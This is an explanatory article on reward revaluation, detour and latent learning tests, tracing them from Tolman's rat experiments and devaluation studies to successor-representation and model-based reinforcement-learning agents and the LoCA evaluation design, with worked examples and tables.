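# Reward revaluation, detour and latent learning tests for deep reinforcement-learning agents

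## What the tests measure and where they come from

Reward revaluation, detour and latent learning tests examine how an animal or artificial agent uses what it has learned. Psychologists devised them in the twentieth century for rats in mazes and lever boxes. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, now run versions of them on software agents. After the agent has learned about an environment, the tester changes one fact about it, such as what a reward is worth or where a corridor leads. The tester then checks whether the agent's choices change at once in places where it has had no new experience.

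Suppose an agent starts each trip in a lobby. The left door leads through hall A to a prize worth 10 points, and the right door leads through hall B to a prize worth 4. After long training, the agent goes left every time. The tester then makes the prize beyond hall A worthless and places the agent directly in hall A, where it repeats the short walk to the prize until it has thoroughly learned the new value. Then the tester returns it to the lobby. An agent that can combine its knowledge of where the left door leads with the prize's new value will turn right on the next trip. An agent that has learned only that turning left earns points will turn left again, even though it has already experienced everything it needs to know to choose better.

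The prize here is the outcome, which is the event an action leads to, and the reward is the number attached to it. Reward revaluation means changing that number while leaving the doors and halls the same. It is called devaluation when the number falls. The walks from hall A are the relearning phase. Immediate adaptation means choosing correctly in the lobby right after this phase, before any new trip from the lobby.

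### States, rewards and values

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out the standard formalism. An environment consists of states $s$ (the lobby, hall A), actions $a$, probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$ that an action taken in one state leads to another, and a reward $R(s)$ for arriving in a state. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones. The value of an action is then the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes the action and follows its policy from there on:

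$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_1) + \gamma R(s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_3) + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left in the lobby has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, because the prize comes on the second step. Turning right has a value of 3.6.

An agent can learn these numbers without ever learning $T$. In Q-learning, the textbook method, it compares its old estimate after every step with the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, and moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way:

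$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Only the entry for the step just taken changes, so the walks from hall A lower the value of walking on from there to zero but leave the value of turning left in the lobby at 9. Back in the lobby, the agent still turns left. If $\eta$ is 0.1, that trip lowers the entry to 8.1, and it takes nine trips to the worthless prize before the entry drops below 3.6 and the agent tries the other door.

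A deep reinforcement-learning agent uses a neural network instead of the table. The network takes an observation, such as the pixels of a camera image, and outputs action values or action probabilities. The agent's learning is stored in the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, which training adjusts in small steps. Since all states share the same weights, an update made in hall A may also make the values in the lobby more or less accurate. A deep agent's behaviour is therefore harder to interpret than a table-based agent's, because its choice in the lobby may change merely because the network processes the two rooms similarly.

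### Four kinds of agent

A model-free agent learns action values or a policy directly from reward, as in the lobby example, without an explicit model for predicting consequences. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, attribute its inflexibility to storing each value as a single sum of all future rewards. The agent has no record of how much of that sum came from prize A, so it cannot subtract that part.

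A successor-based agent learns how often it will visit each state if it keeps to its current policy, and separately learns the reward at each state. The table of expected visits is called the successor representation. The agent combines the visits and rewards to compute action values, so a new reward can change its choices in distant states without it having to travel from those states to the reward again. Successor features extend this method to environments with too many states to list. The agent describes every state using the same set of features and predicts how much of each feature it will encounter.

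A model-based agent learns to predict the next state and reward. It may search through predicted futures when it chooses an action, or use the predictions beforehand to train a policy.

A meta-learned agent is trained on many related tasks and learns to adapt to a new one through its recurrent memory or the context it takes as input, without changing its weights. The term "meta-learned" describes how the agent was trained but doesn't specify what computation it performs.

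### Rats in mazes

The animal experiments grew out of a dispute about what reward does. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response but is not itself part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what leads to what, in something like a map. Ordinary maze training cannot distinguish between these views, because a rat's getting faster at reaching food is consistent with both.

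In 1929, Hugh Blodgett tested whether rats could learn a maze without a food reward. He ran hungry rats through the maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second from the third day, and a third from the seventh. For the first six days, the third group was fed later in the home cage. On Thorndike's view, the unrewarded runs should have taught the rats almost nothing about the route, but errors in the second and third groups fell steeply right after they first found food in the maze.

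Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the idea in 1930 with one group of rats that always found food, one that never did, and one that found it from day 11. *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary from Macmillan, reports that the late-rewarded rats did as well on day 12 as the rats that had eaten there every day. One meal could hardly have taught them the whole route. Tolman interpreted this to mean that reward affects whether an animal performs what it has learned more than whether it learns (Ormrod, 2008). In latent learning, the animal learns the layout without reward and shows that knowledge only when a reward makes it useful.

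The result is real but depends on how the rats spend the unrewarded days. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an older study by Karn and Munn in which the kind of pre-exposure, from confinement alone to free exploration ending at the empty food place, markedly affected later learning. A tester who reports whether an agent showed latent learning therefore has to say what the agent did during pre-exposure.

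Tolman's detour mazes applied the same dispute to how rats choose routes. In the best-known experiment, also from 1930, Tolman and Honzik gave rats short, medium and long paths to food, and the rats came to prefer them in that order. The short and medium paths shared their final stretch. When a block stood early on the short path, the rats backed up and took the medium one, which a simple ranking of habits would also produce. In the critical trial, the block stood on the shared stretch. A rat relying only on ranked habits should try the medium path next and run into the same block, but the rats mostly went straight to the long path. They had evidently learned something about how the paths joined.

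The evidence for shortcuts is weaker than the evidence for detours. In the 1946 sunburst maze, Tolman and colleagues trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. Many of the rats chose the path that pointed toward the food, and this result became major evidence for cognitive maps. However, the meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting in this maze. This need not count against the detour results, because a shortcut requires an animal to infer a path it has never taken, while a detour requires it to choose among paths it has already walked.

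What Tolman meant by a map is also disputed. His group defined "the rat expects food at this place" by behaviour, as a readiness to take the path pointing there when the usual one is blocked. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later readers distort Tolman when they make him a founder of explanation by mental representation. The experiments are valid on either reading, but they were designed to test what an animal will do, and inferring what is in its head requires a separate argument.

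### The lever and the pellet

Devaluation experiments studied the same question using a box with a lever instead of a maze. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the earned food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group. When the rats had the lever again, pressing no longer produced food, and the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

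The second food served as a control. Both groups had acquired an aversion, so general queasiness or a dislike of eating in that box could not explain the difference between them. A later check, in which pressing produced food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference therefore depended on the link between pressing and the particular food it had produced.

Experimenters withhold the food during the test, which psychologists call testing in extinction, so that the rat can't learn the pellets' new value by eating them. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat acting purely from habit would press, taste a pellet it now dislikes, and begin to press less. Within a session, its record might look much like that of a rat that had worked things out beforehand. The lobby agent shows the same problem, since it takes the wrong door nine times, but over a hundred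 trips a tester would see mostly correct choices. Rats also learn from the empty food tray, and all of them slow down, so experimenters have to compare the test group with a control group that meets the same empty tray.

After moderate training, rats press less for a food that has been devalued, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Drummond and Niv give about four daily sessions as typical of moderate training and fifteen as typical of extensive training. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, points out that an overtrained rat keeps pressing even though it would refuse the pellet if offered one. The rat has therefore learned the food's new value, but this doesn't reduce its pressing. Psychologists call pressing goal-directed if it drops when the food is devalued, and a habit if it doesn't.

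The amount of practice is a poor guide to whether a habit has formed. In one procedure from Bouton's laboratory, a 30-second tone signalled that pressing could earn food, and devaluing the food still reduced pressing after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings of press and pellet. Other procedures produce habits after about 360. The difference was in how predictable the food was. Only about half of the tones had brought a pellet, and when the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring one, a habit formed. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is certain. Dickinson had earlier proposed that habits form because overtrained animals work so steadily that they no longer experience any correlation between how much they press and how much they get.

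*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever while hungry and were then tested when less hungry. The study found no detectable drop in pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state. Feeding a rat does not by itself teach it that pellets are worth less when it is less hungry. If a rat that has never eaten the pellets in that state keeps pressing, the test does not show whether the pressing is habitual.

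### Habit as model-free learning

The now-dominant interpretation comes from Daw, Niv and Dayan's *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), which equates habit with model-free learning and goal-directed control with model-based search. Model-free learning stores a value without linking it to the particular food that produced it, so the value cannot change when the food's worth does. Model-based search computes its prediction when needed by chaining together what each action leads to, so it reflects the food's new worth immediately.

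On their account, the brain runs both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain about the action. The model makes better use of scarce experience, so the brain relies on it early in training. But each step of search adds error, so with enough practice the stored value becomes the less uncertain of the two. The theory also accounts for some awkward findings. When two actions earn two different foods, pressing stays sensitive to devaluation despite long training. On this theory, that is because experience is spread more thinly over each action. Drummond and Niv describe rats that had to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. Those tested after eating their fill kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. The chain is one step from the food, so the search there is short and adds less error.

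This equation has been very useful, but it is disputed on several grounds. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) argue against a strict separation of the two systems. They had people learn which of two first choices gave more reward, then let them discover that the other choice led to a screen with far larger rewards. When people returned to the first choice, the game ended after one step, so they could no longer reach those larger rewards. A pure planner should therefore ignore them, whereas a pure model-free learner would never have connected them with the first choice. People's choices better fitted a third arrangement, DYNA, in which a learned model generates imaginary experience and a model-free system trains on it between choices. They do not claim to have ruled out every rival explanation. But if DYNA is possible, an agent can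 act from stored values and still pass a devaluation test, provided the model has had time to update them.

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) offers another rival account, in which habits are chains of actions that the animal selects as a unit. A rat partway through such a chain would carry on regardless of the outcome, without needing a stored value for each step.

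The evidence that overtraining produces habits in people is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried five times to produce habits this way and failed each time, including in two attempts to replicate the only published success they knew of. They also note that most such tasks cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, since either will make a person keep responding for an outcome that has lost its value.

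The two-way division is incomplete for artificial agents. Carvalho and colleagues place the successor representation between the two. An agent that uses it can combine stored predictions of future states with a new reward when it chooses, without step-by-step search. Such an agent can therefore turn right in the lobby on the first trip after devaluation, even though it has no model of which door leads where.

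## Choosing the change and predicting each agent's response

The lobby test cannot distinguish a successor-based agent from a model-based one, because both turn right on the first trip after the prize loses its value. Separating them takes a different kind of change. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, divide the classic experiments by what the tester alters. Latent learning and devaluation experiments alter rewards but not routes, while detour tests alter transitions, for instance by blocking a passage. Researchers have traditionally taken success with either kind of change as a sign of model-based learning, as *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out. Success after a reward change is not enough to show this, because a successor-based agent can also succeed.

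### Future visits and present rewards

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation (SR) in 1993. For an agent with a fixed policy $\pi$, it is a table $M$ with one row and one column for every state. The entry $M(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of future visits to $s'$ by an agent that starts in $s$:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}[s_{t+1}=s'] \;\middle|\; s_0=s\right]$$

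The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies the expected visits by the rewards and adds up:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

This version starts counting at the next state, as Carvalho and colleagues do, which suits a reward the agent receives on entering a state. Russek and colleagues also count the state the agent starts in. The predictions below are the same under both conventions because the start states give no reward.

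Suppose an agent in the lobby keeps a separate row for each action. It expects 0.9 discounted visits to prize A after turning left, and 0.9 to prize B after turning right. When prize A falls from 10 to 0, turning left is worth $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ and turning right is worth $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. Choosing requires only one weighted sum per action, but the agent has to store a table that has a million entries for an environment with 1,000 states.

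An agent can learn $M$ by temporal-difference learning, the method of nudging an estimate towards a slightly later estimate that Q-learning also uses. After a step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates the whole row for $s$, one entry for each state $\tilde{s}$:

$$M(s,\tilde{s}) \leftarrow M(s,\tilde{s}) + \eta\left[\mathbb{I}[s'=\tilde{s}] + \gamma M(s',\tilde{s}) - M(s,\tilde{s})\right]$$

The bracket compares the old count with the visit the agent has just made plus the visits it expects from $s'$ onwards. Only the row for the state it has just left changes. Rows for earlier states keep their old numbers until the agent passes through those states again, which makes the SR inflexible. Whether people learn an SR by this rule is an open question. According to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, researchers have often assumed that they do, without knowing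 how people acquire one.

### Six states and two changes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used a task that separates the three kinds of learner. Participants first learned two sequences. State 1 led to state 3 and then to state 5, which paid 10 dollars. State 2 led to state 4 and then to state 6, which paid 1 dollar. Participants came to prefer state 1.

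In the relearning phase, participants see only the second half of each sequence, starting from states 3 and 4. Under reward revaluation, the payoffs swap, so state 5 pays 1 dollar and state 6 pays 10. Under transition revaluation, the payoffs stay the same, but state 3 now leads to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Participants then choose between states 1 and 2, which they have not seen since the first phase. State 2 is now the correct choice in both conditions.

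Every sequence ends after two steps, so the sums stay finite even with no discounting, and $\gamma$ can be 1.

A model-free learner stores a value for each state. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) describes the rule it uses to adjust these values. A change in reward affects earlier states one at a time, as the learner steps from each state to the next. After the first phase, $V(1)=10$ and $V(2)=1$. Relearning correctly changes $V(3)$ to 1 and $V(4)$ to 10. But the learner takes no step from state 1 or 2 during relearning, so it still values them at 10 and 1 and picks state 1.

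A model-based learner chooses state 2 after both reward and transition revaluation, because it stores where each state leads and what each state pays. After reward revaluation, it calculates that the path from 1 to 3 to 5 pays 1 dollar and the path from 2 to 4 to 6 pays 10. After transition revaluation, it calculates that the path from 1 to 3 to 6 pays 1 dollar and the path from 2 to 4 to 5 pays 10.

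For the SR learner, the first phase gives $M(1,5)=1$ and $M(2,6)=1$, with zeros for $M(1,6)$ and $M(2,5)$. Reward revaluation leaves these entries correct. With the new payoffs, $V(1) = 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 10 = 1$ and $V(2) = 0 \times 1 + 1 \times 10 = 10$, so the learner picks state 2. After transition revaluation the payoffs are the old ones and rows 1 and 2 are out of date:

| Row of $M$ | Visits learned in the first phase | After transition relearning | True visits now |
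|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 (stale) | 3 and 6 |
| State 2 | 4 and 6 | 4 and 6 (stale) | 4 and 5 |
| State 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| State 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The learner computes $V(1) = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 1 = 10$ and $V(2) = 0 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 = 1$, and picks state 1. These values are inconsistent with its value for state 3, which it correctly sets to 1, because state 1 leads only to state 3. A tester who offers both choices, 3 against 4 and 1 against 2, can therefore distinguish an agent that missed the change from one that updated its values for states 3 and 4 but not for states 1 and 2.

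| Learner | $V(1)$ and $V(2)$ after reward revaluation | $V(1)$ and $V(2)$ after transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| SR | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Model-based | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

If the SR learner could start from states 1 and 2 again, with a learning rate of 0.1, each trip would close a tenth of the gap between the starting state's estimated value and its correct value. After $n$ trips from each start, $V(1) = 1 + 9(0.9)^n$ and $V(2) = 10 - 9(0.9)^n$, so the two values cross on the seventh trip. A model-free learner with the same learning rate follows the same curve, because with fixed payoffs the update of $M$ is equivalent to an ordinary update of $V$. If either learner always takes the start with the higher value, it never recovers, because $V(1)$ falls towards 1 without reaching it, while $V(2)$ stays at 1 because the learner never tries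 state 2.

Carvalho and colleagues explain why testing both conditions is useful. A model-free learner fails both, a model-based learner passes both, and any fixed mixture of these learners scores the same in both. A learner that uses the SR can score differently in the two conditions.

### Policy revaluation

But a model-based learner could also produce the gap if it learned new payoffs faster than new routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which ran a multi-stage version of the task with 130 low-risk drinkers, simulated such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

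Suppose this learner does the six-state task and sees each relearning sequence only once. Under reward revaluation, its estimate for state 5 drops to 1.9 and its estimate for state 6 rises to 9.1, so it correctly picks state 2. Under transition revaluation, it now gives state 3 a 30 per cent chance of leading to state 6. State 1 is then worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 1 = 7.3$ and state 2 is worth 3.7, so it picks state 1, as an SR learner would. A tester who ended the relearning phase here could mistake a planner for an SR learner. After a second viewing, state 1 is worth 5.41 and state 2 is worth 5.59, so the learner picks state 2.

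Momennejad and colleagues addressed this by adding policy revaluation, in which a reward change makes a previously rejected choice the best one. Because participants now chose their own path, they rarely visited low-reward states, and an SR learned from that behaviour would barely include those states.

For example, start 1 leads to a junction where the agent can go to X for 10 points or Y for 1, and start 2 leads to Z, which gives 12 points. A trained agent would take X at the junction, so it values start 1 at 10 and prefers start 2. The tester then places the agent directly at Y, where it finds 20 points, and afterwards lets it choose between the two starts again.

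- The model-free learner compares its stored values, 10 and 12, and stays with start 2.
- The SR learner has $M(1,X)=1$ and $M(1,Y)=0$. It computes $1 \times 10 + 0 \times 20 = 10$ for start 1 and also stays with start 2, even though it has learned that Y pays 20.
- The model-based learner looks ahead to the junction and takes the better option there, $\max(10, 20) = 20$. It switches to start 1.

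A planner that learns rewards quickly and transitions slowly would switch too, because the routes have not changed. It should do as well here as under ordinary reward revaluation. An SR learner should do about as badly as under transition revaluation.

That last prediction depends on how the agent behaved during training. If it chose Y on a fraction $p$ of its visits to the junction, the SR would give start 1 a value of $10(1-p) + 20p = 10 + 10p$, which exceeds 12 when $p$ is above 0.2. An SR learned from random choices ($p = 0.5$) gives 15, so the agent passes the test. The tester therefore needs to know how often the agent chose Y before Y became valuable, because an agent that explores a lot may pass without any planning.

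Russek and colleagues also describe an agent that passes transition revaluation and still fails policy revaluation. They call it SR-MB. It stores the single-step transitions $T^{\pi}$ that it expects under its usual behaviour, and works out $M$ afresh before each choice. With visits counted from the next state, the formula is

$$M^{\pi} = T^{\pi}(I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the six-state task, the new step from 3 to 6 feeds straight into row 1, so the agent picks state 2. At the junction, however, $T^{\pi}$ still has the agent going to X every time, and start 1 stays at 10. This is why the tester should deliver the agent to Y directly. An agent that got to choose at the junction during relearning could learn its own new habit there, and the test would no longer separate it from a full planner.

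### What people do

People's behavior doesn't match that of any of the pure learners. Carvalho and colleagues report that participants adapted to both reward and transition changes, but did significantly better with reward changes. After policy revaluation, people performed much as they did after transition revaluation, and significantly worse than after reward revaluation.

A pure SR learner would not have adapted to the new transitions. A pure planner, or a planner mixed with a model-free system, would have handled both changes equally well. Slow learning of transitions cannot explain the policy result, because no transition changed. People seem to have something like an SR and some way of correcting it, for which there are at least three candidates.

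The simplest way to combine a model-based estimate with an SR estimate is a weighted mixture, in which a person gives weight $w$ to the first and $1-w$ to the second. Suppose both estimates favour state 1 by 9 dollars before the change. Reward revaluation reverses both. Transition revaluation reverses only the model-based one, so the net preference for state 2 is $9w - 9(1-w) = 18w - 9$ dollars. A person with $w = 0.7$ then prefers state 2 by 3.60 dollars, while a person with $w = 0.3$ still prefers state 1, but by 3.60 dollars instead of 9. Counting correct choices would miss the second person's partial adaptation, so it is better to measure how far the preference has moved.

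Carvalho and colleagues describe the human pattern as this kind of mixture of model-based and SR learning. Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess (2019), in *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences*, describe Momennejad and colleagues' proposed hybrid as an SR learner that also replays past transitions. The two accounts may give similar scores, but a planner does its computation when it chooses, whereas a learner that relies on replay does it earlier, between choices.

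### Replay between choices

In DYNA, which Gershman and colleagues favoured to explain their own data, an agent trains on remembered or imagined steps as if it were taking them. After transition relearning in the six-state task, a model-free agent could replay the old steps from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4. Replaying each step once moves $V(1)$ a tenth of the way towards the new value of state 3, and $V(2)$ a tenth of the way towards that of state 4. By the arithmetic above, seven replays of each step are enough for the agent to pick state 2 on its first real choice, with no new experience from either start and no planning at the moment of choice.

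Russek and colleagues apply the same idea to the SR in SR-Dyna, which replays remembered steps to update expected visits. Each update is computed as if the agent will next take whichever action looks best under the current rewards, even if it actually took a different one at the time. In the junction example, replaying the step from start 1 now shifts its expected visits toward Y. After three replays at a learning rate of 0.1, start 1 is worth 12.71 and overtakes start 2.

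In maze simulations, 10,000 replayed steps let SR-Dyna solve a policy revaluation task. With enough replay, both SR-Dyna and an ordinary model-free agent passed all three kinds of test. With too little, the model-free agent failed all three, while SR-Dyna still passed reward revaluation because its stored visits were already correct for that test. SR-Dyna samples recent steps more often than old ones. Otherwise, after a transition change, the agent would keep replaying the old step from state 3 to state 5 and partly undo what it had just learned.

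The best evidence that people do something like this comes from Gershman and colleagues. They varied how much spare time and attention people had after learning about the large second-stage rewards, then measured how much more often people made the first choice that used to lead to those rewards. In the first experiment, with 119 students, the share of such choices rose from 0.12 to 0.56. Among students who had to count tones while learning the second-stage rewards, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.41.

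The tone counters had also learned those rewards less well, which alone might explain the difference. A second experiment, with 172 students, makes that less likely. With 50 relearning trials instead of 30, the tone counters still did worse on the second-stage choices, but they shifted their first choice about as much as everyone else, from 0.10 to 0.54. In a third experiment, all 106 students counted tones, and some then rested for three minutes while listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. Neither group received any further information, but the rested group ended at 0.54 and the others at 0.40.

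If people had been planning when they chose, counting tones during the final choices should have made those choices worse. Gershman and colleagues found no detectable effect in groups of 40 and 92 people, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about four to one and five to one. The effects of load and rest in the earlier experiments were only modestly significant. The experiments also changed what people knew about rewards but not the transitions, so they support the idea that people revise values between choices but don't show that people repair an SR this way after a route changes.

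### Updating states the agent has not revisited

Geerts and colleagues get partial transition revaluation without replay. Their agent treats each entry of $M$ as uncertain. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking uncertain quantities, to estimate every entry and the covariance of every pair of entries, which measures how their errors vary together.

The covariances come from ordinary experience. Each step from state 1 to state 3 is evidence that the expected visits from state 1 should match those from state 3, apart from the visit just made. The agent thus learns that if it has underestimated $M(3,6)$, it has probably underestimated $M(1,6)$ as well. When it later sees state 3 lead to state 6, it corrects both. In symbols, with $m$ for all the entries of $M$ written as one long vector, $\phi$ for what the agent observes and $\hat{\phi}$ for what it predicted,

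$$m \leftarrow m + K(\phi - \hat{\phi}), \qquad K = C_{m\phi}\,C_{\phi}^{-1}$$

Here $C_{m\phi}$ is the covariance between the entries and the prediction error, and $C_{\phi}$ is the covariance of the prediction error. Ordinary temporal-difference learning updates only the row of the state the agent just left, using one learning rate for the whole row. The matrix $K$ gives each entry its own rate, so a row can change without the agent revisiting that state.

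Geerts and colleagues simulated the six-state task with 50 trials per phase and a discount factor of 0.9. Their agent adapted partly to the new transitions, as people do. Memory use grows quickly with the number of states. Six states give 36 entries in $M$ and 1,296 covariances, and a hundred states would give 100 million covariances, though approximations can reduce this. Geerts and colleagues assumed deterministic transitions and a fixed, deterministic policy, and left policy revaluation for later work.

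A rest before the test can help distinguish this account from replay. A Kalman learner revises distant states as soon as it sees the new step, so the rest should make little difference to it, but an agent that depends on replay should improve. Gershman and colleagues found that rest helped, which supports replay, at least for changes of reward.

### Predictions by agent and change

The table below assumes that the agent has fully learned the change during relearning and has had no new experience from the tested states. Russek and colleagues report that in their simulations, bad parameters could make a capable algorithm fail a test, but no choice of parameters let an incapable one pass. An unexpected pass is therefore stronger evidence that an agent is mislabeled than an unexpected failure.

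The predictions are exact only for agents that store separate numbers for each state, which excludes deep networks, including those that learn successor features. A model-based agent that uses its model only to train a policy belongs in the replay row, because its choices change only after that training.

| Agent | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
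| Model-free, no replay | Fails | Fails | Fails | The values of the start states change only after new trips from them |
| Model-free with replay | Passes with enough replay | Passes with enough replay | Passes with enough replay | Replayed steps carry the new value back to the start states |
| SR, no replay | Passes | Fails | Fails if training rarely included the newly best choice | The agent has the new rewards, but the start states' rows of $M$ are stale |
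| SR recomputed at each choice (SR-MB) | Passes | Passes | Fails | It uses the new transitions but assumes the old policy |
| SR with replay (SR-Dyna) | Passes even without replay | Passes with enough replay | Passes with enough replay | Replay updates the visits using the currently best actions |
| Kalman-filter SR | Passes | Passes in part | Not yet simulated by Geerts and colleagues | Learned covariances adjust rows for states the agent has not revisited |
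| Model-based, planning at each choice | Passes | Passes | Passes | It combines current transitions and rewards and picks the best action at every step |
| Meta-learned | Depends on training | Depends on training | Depends on training | The label does not specify what the agent's memory computes |

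## Building the experiment: phases, controls and scores

The predictions above assume that the agent has fully learned the change and has had no new experience from the tested states. A tester can secure both conditions in four steps:

1. Train the agent on the original task until its performance stops improving and comes close to the best possible.
2. Change the reward, then start every new episode in a small region around the change that the agent cannot leave. This is the relearning phase.
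3. Freeze learning.
4. Start the agent in states outside the region and record its choices.

Freezing the agent's learning replaces the psychologists' test in extinction. Unlike a rat, a software agent can reach the devalued prize any number of times during the test, as long as nothing it meets there alters its later choices. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, say that updates have to stop to the agent's weights, its internal models and its replay buffer, the store of past steps on which many deep agents train. A recurrent agent also has a memory that changes while its weights stay fixed. Before each test episode, the tester should restore this memory to its state at the end of relearning, and should score only what the agent does before it reaches a reward.

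### The LoCA design

The standard version of this procedure for artificial agents is Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends, and only these give rewards. In the first task, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2. In the second, T1's reward drops to 1, while T2's reward and the routes stay the same. A one-way passage surrounds T1, so an agent that starts inside it can only end up at T1. During relearning the agent always starts there, so it learns T1's new reward without seeing the rest of the environment.

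The first experiments used a grid of 25 by 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. An agent that is $d_1$ steps from T1 and $d_2$ steps from T2 compares $4 \times 0.97^{d_1-1}$ with $2 \times 0.97^{d_2-1}$. It should prefer T1 when

$$0.97^{\,d_1-d_2} > \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad d_1-d_2 < \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.97} \approx 22.8$$

T1 is therefore the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. After the change, T1 gives a reward of 1 and T2 a reward of 2, so T2 is the better choice unless it is at least 23 steps farther away than T1. For example, from a square 10 steps from T1 and 14 from T2, T1 is worth 3.04 and T2 is worth 1.35 before the change. Afterwards, T1 is worth 0.76 and T2 is still worth 1.35.

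The high discount factor matters. In a corridor with a terminal at each end and 23 squares in between, ignoring the one-way passage, a discount factor of 0.97 makes the best direction reverse in all 23 squares. At 0.9, the threshold falls to 7 steps and the best direction reverses only in the middle 7 squares, so an agent tested in any of the other 16 would be right to keep to its old route.

LoCA is also harder for a successor-based agent than the lobby test was. In the lobby, the right-hand door led to prize B whatever the agent did next. In the corridor, an agent trained on the first task heads for T1 from every square, turning back even after a step towards T2. Its table therefore contains almost no expected visits to T2 except from the adjacent square. When the reward at T1 drops to 1, the agent lowers T1's value but still finds no better option. This makes LoCA a policy revaluation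 test, and a successor-based agent without replay should fail it unless its training included many trips to T2.

Testers can build the design into many existing tasks. In Mountain Car, a standard task, an underpowered cart has to climb a hill. Van Seijen and colleagues made the hilltop T1 and added T2 at the bottom of the valley, which the cart reaches by nearly stopping there. Near the hilltop, they made every action push the cart to the right so that it could not turn back. Their definition of the setup also covers a local change in transitions, but their experiments changed only the reward.

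Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) stress in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that LoCA is an analytical tool, not a benchmark. It isolates the ability to apply new information to states the agent has not recently visited. A good score is not evidence that the agent explores well or can handle a difficult task.

### Regret as a score

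The original design had a third phase, in which the agent trained on the changed task with the whole environment open to it. At regular intervals the testers paused training and ran ten episodes from starting points about midway between the terminals. They recorded the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which the agent reached T2 within 40 steps. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-f_i)\,\Delta_{\text{train}}$$

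Here $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is the number of training steps between tests. Suppose the tester runs a test every 500 steps and the agent scores 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and then 1 every time. Its regret is $(1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) \times 500 = 1{,}150$ steps. An agent that adapted fully during relearning scores 1 on the first test and has a regret of 0. If an agent never solves the new task, the sum grows without limit, so the tester has to stop summing after a fixed number of tests.

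To check the measure, van Seijen and colleagues applied it to table-based agents whose workings they knew. Two of them, Q-learning and Sarsa(0.95), were model-free. Sarsa(0.95) passes each reward back along much of the path that led to it. The other agents learned a model of the environment. One of these updated only the value of its current state at each step. Another used value iteration, which recalculates the values of all states from the model until they are consistent with one another.

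They also handicapped some agents. One handicap cut the learning rate to a tenth, and another added an irrelevant random variable to the state. The extra variable imitated a poor representation by multiplying the number of states the agent had to learn about. The table gives average regret over ten runs, in thousands of training steps.

| Agent | Regret when learning the second task from scratch | LoCA regret |
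|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(0.95) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Model, one-step planning | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Model, one-step planning, ten times as many states | 85.61 | 15.67 |
| Model, full value iteration | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Model, full value iteration, a tenth of the learning rate | 78.79 | 0.00 |
| Model, full value iteration, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0.00 |

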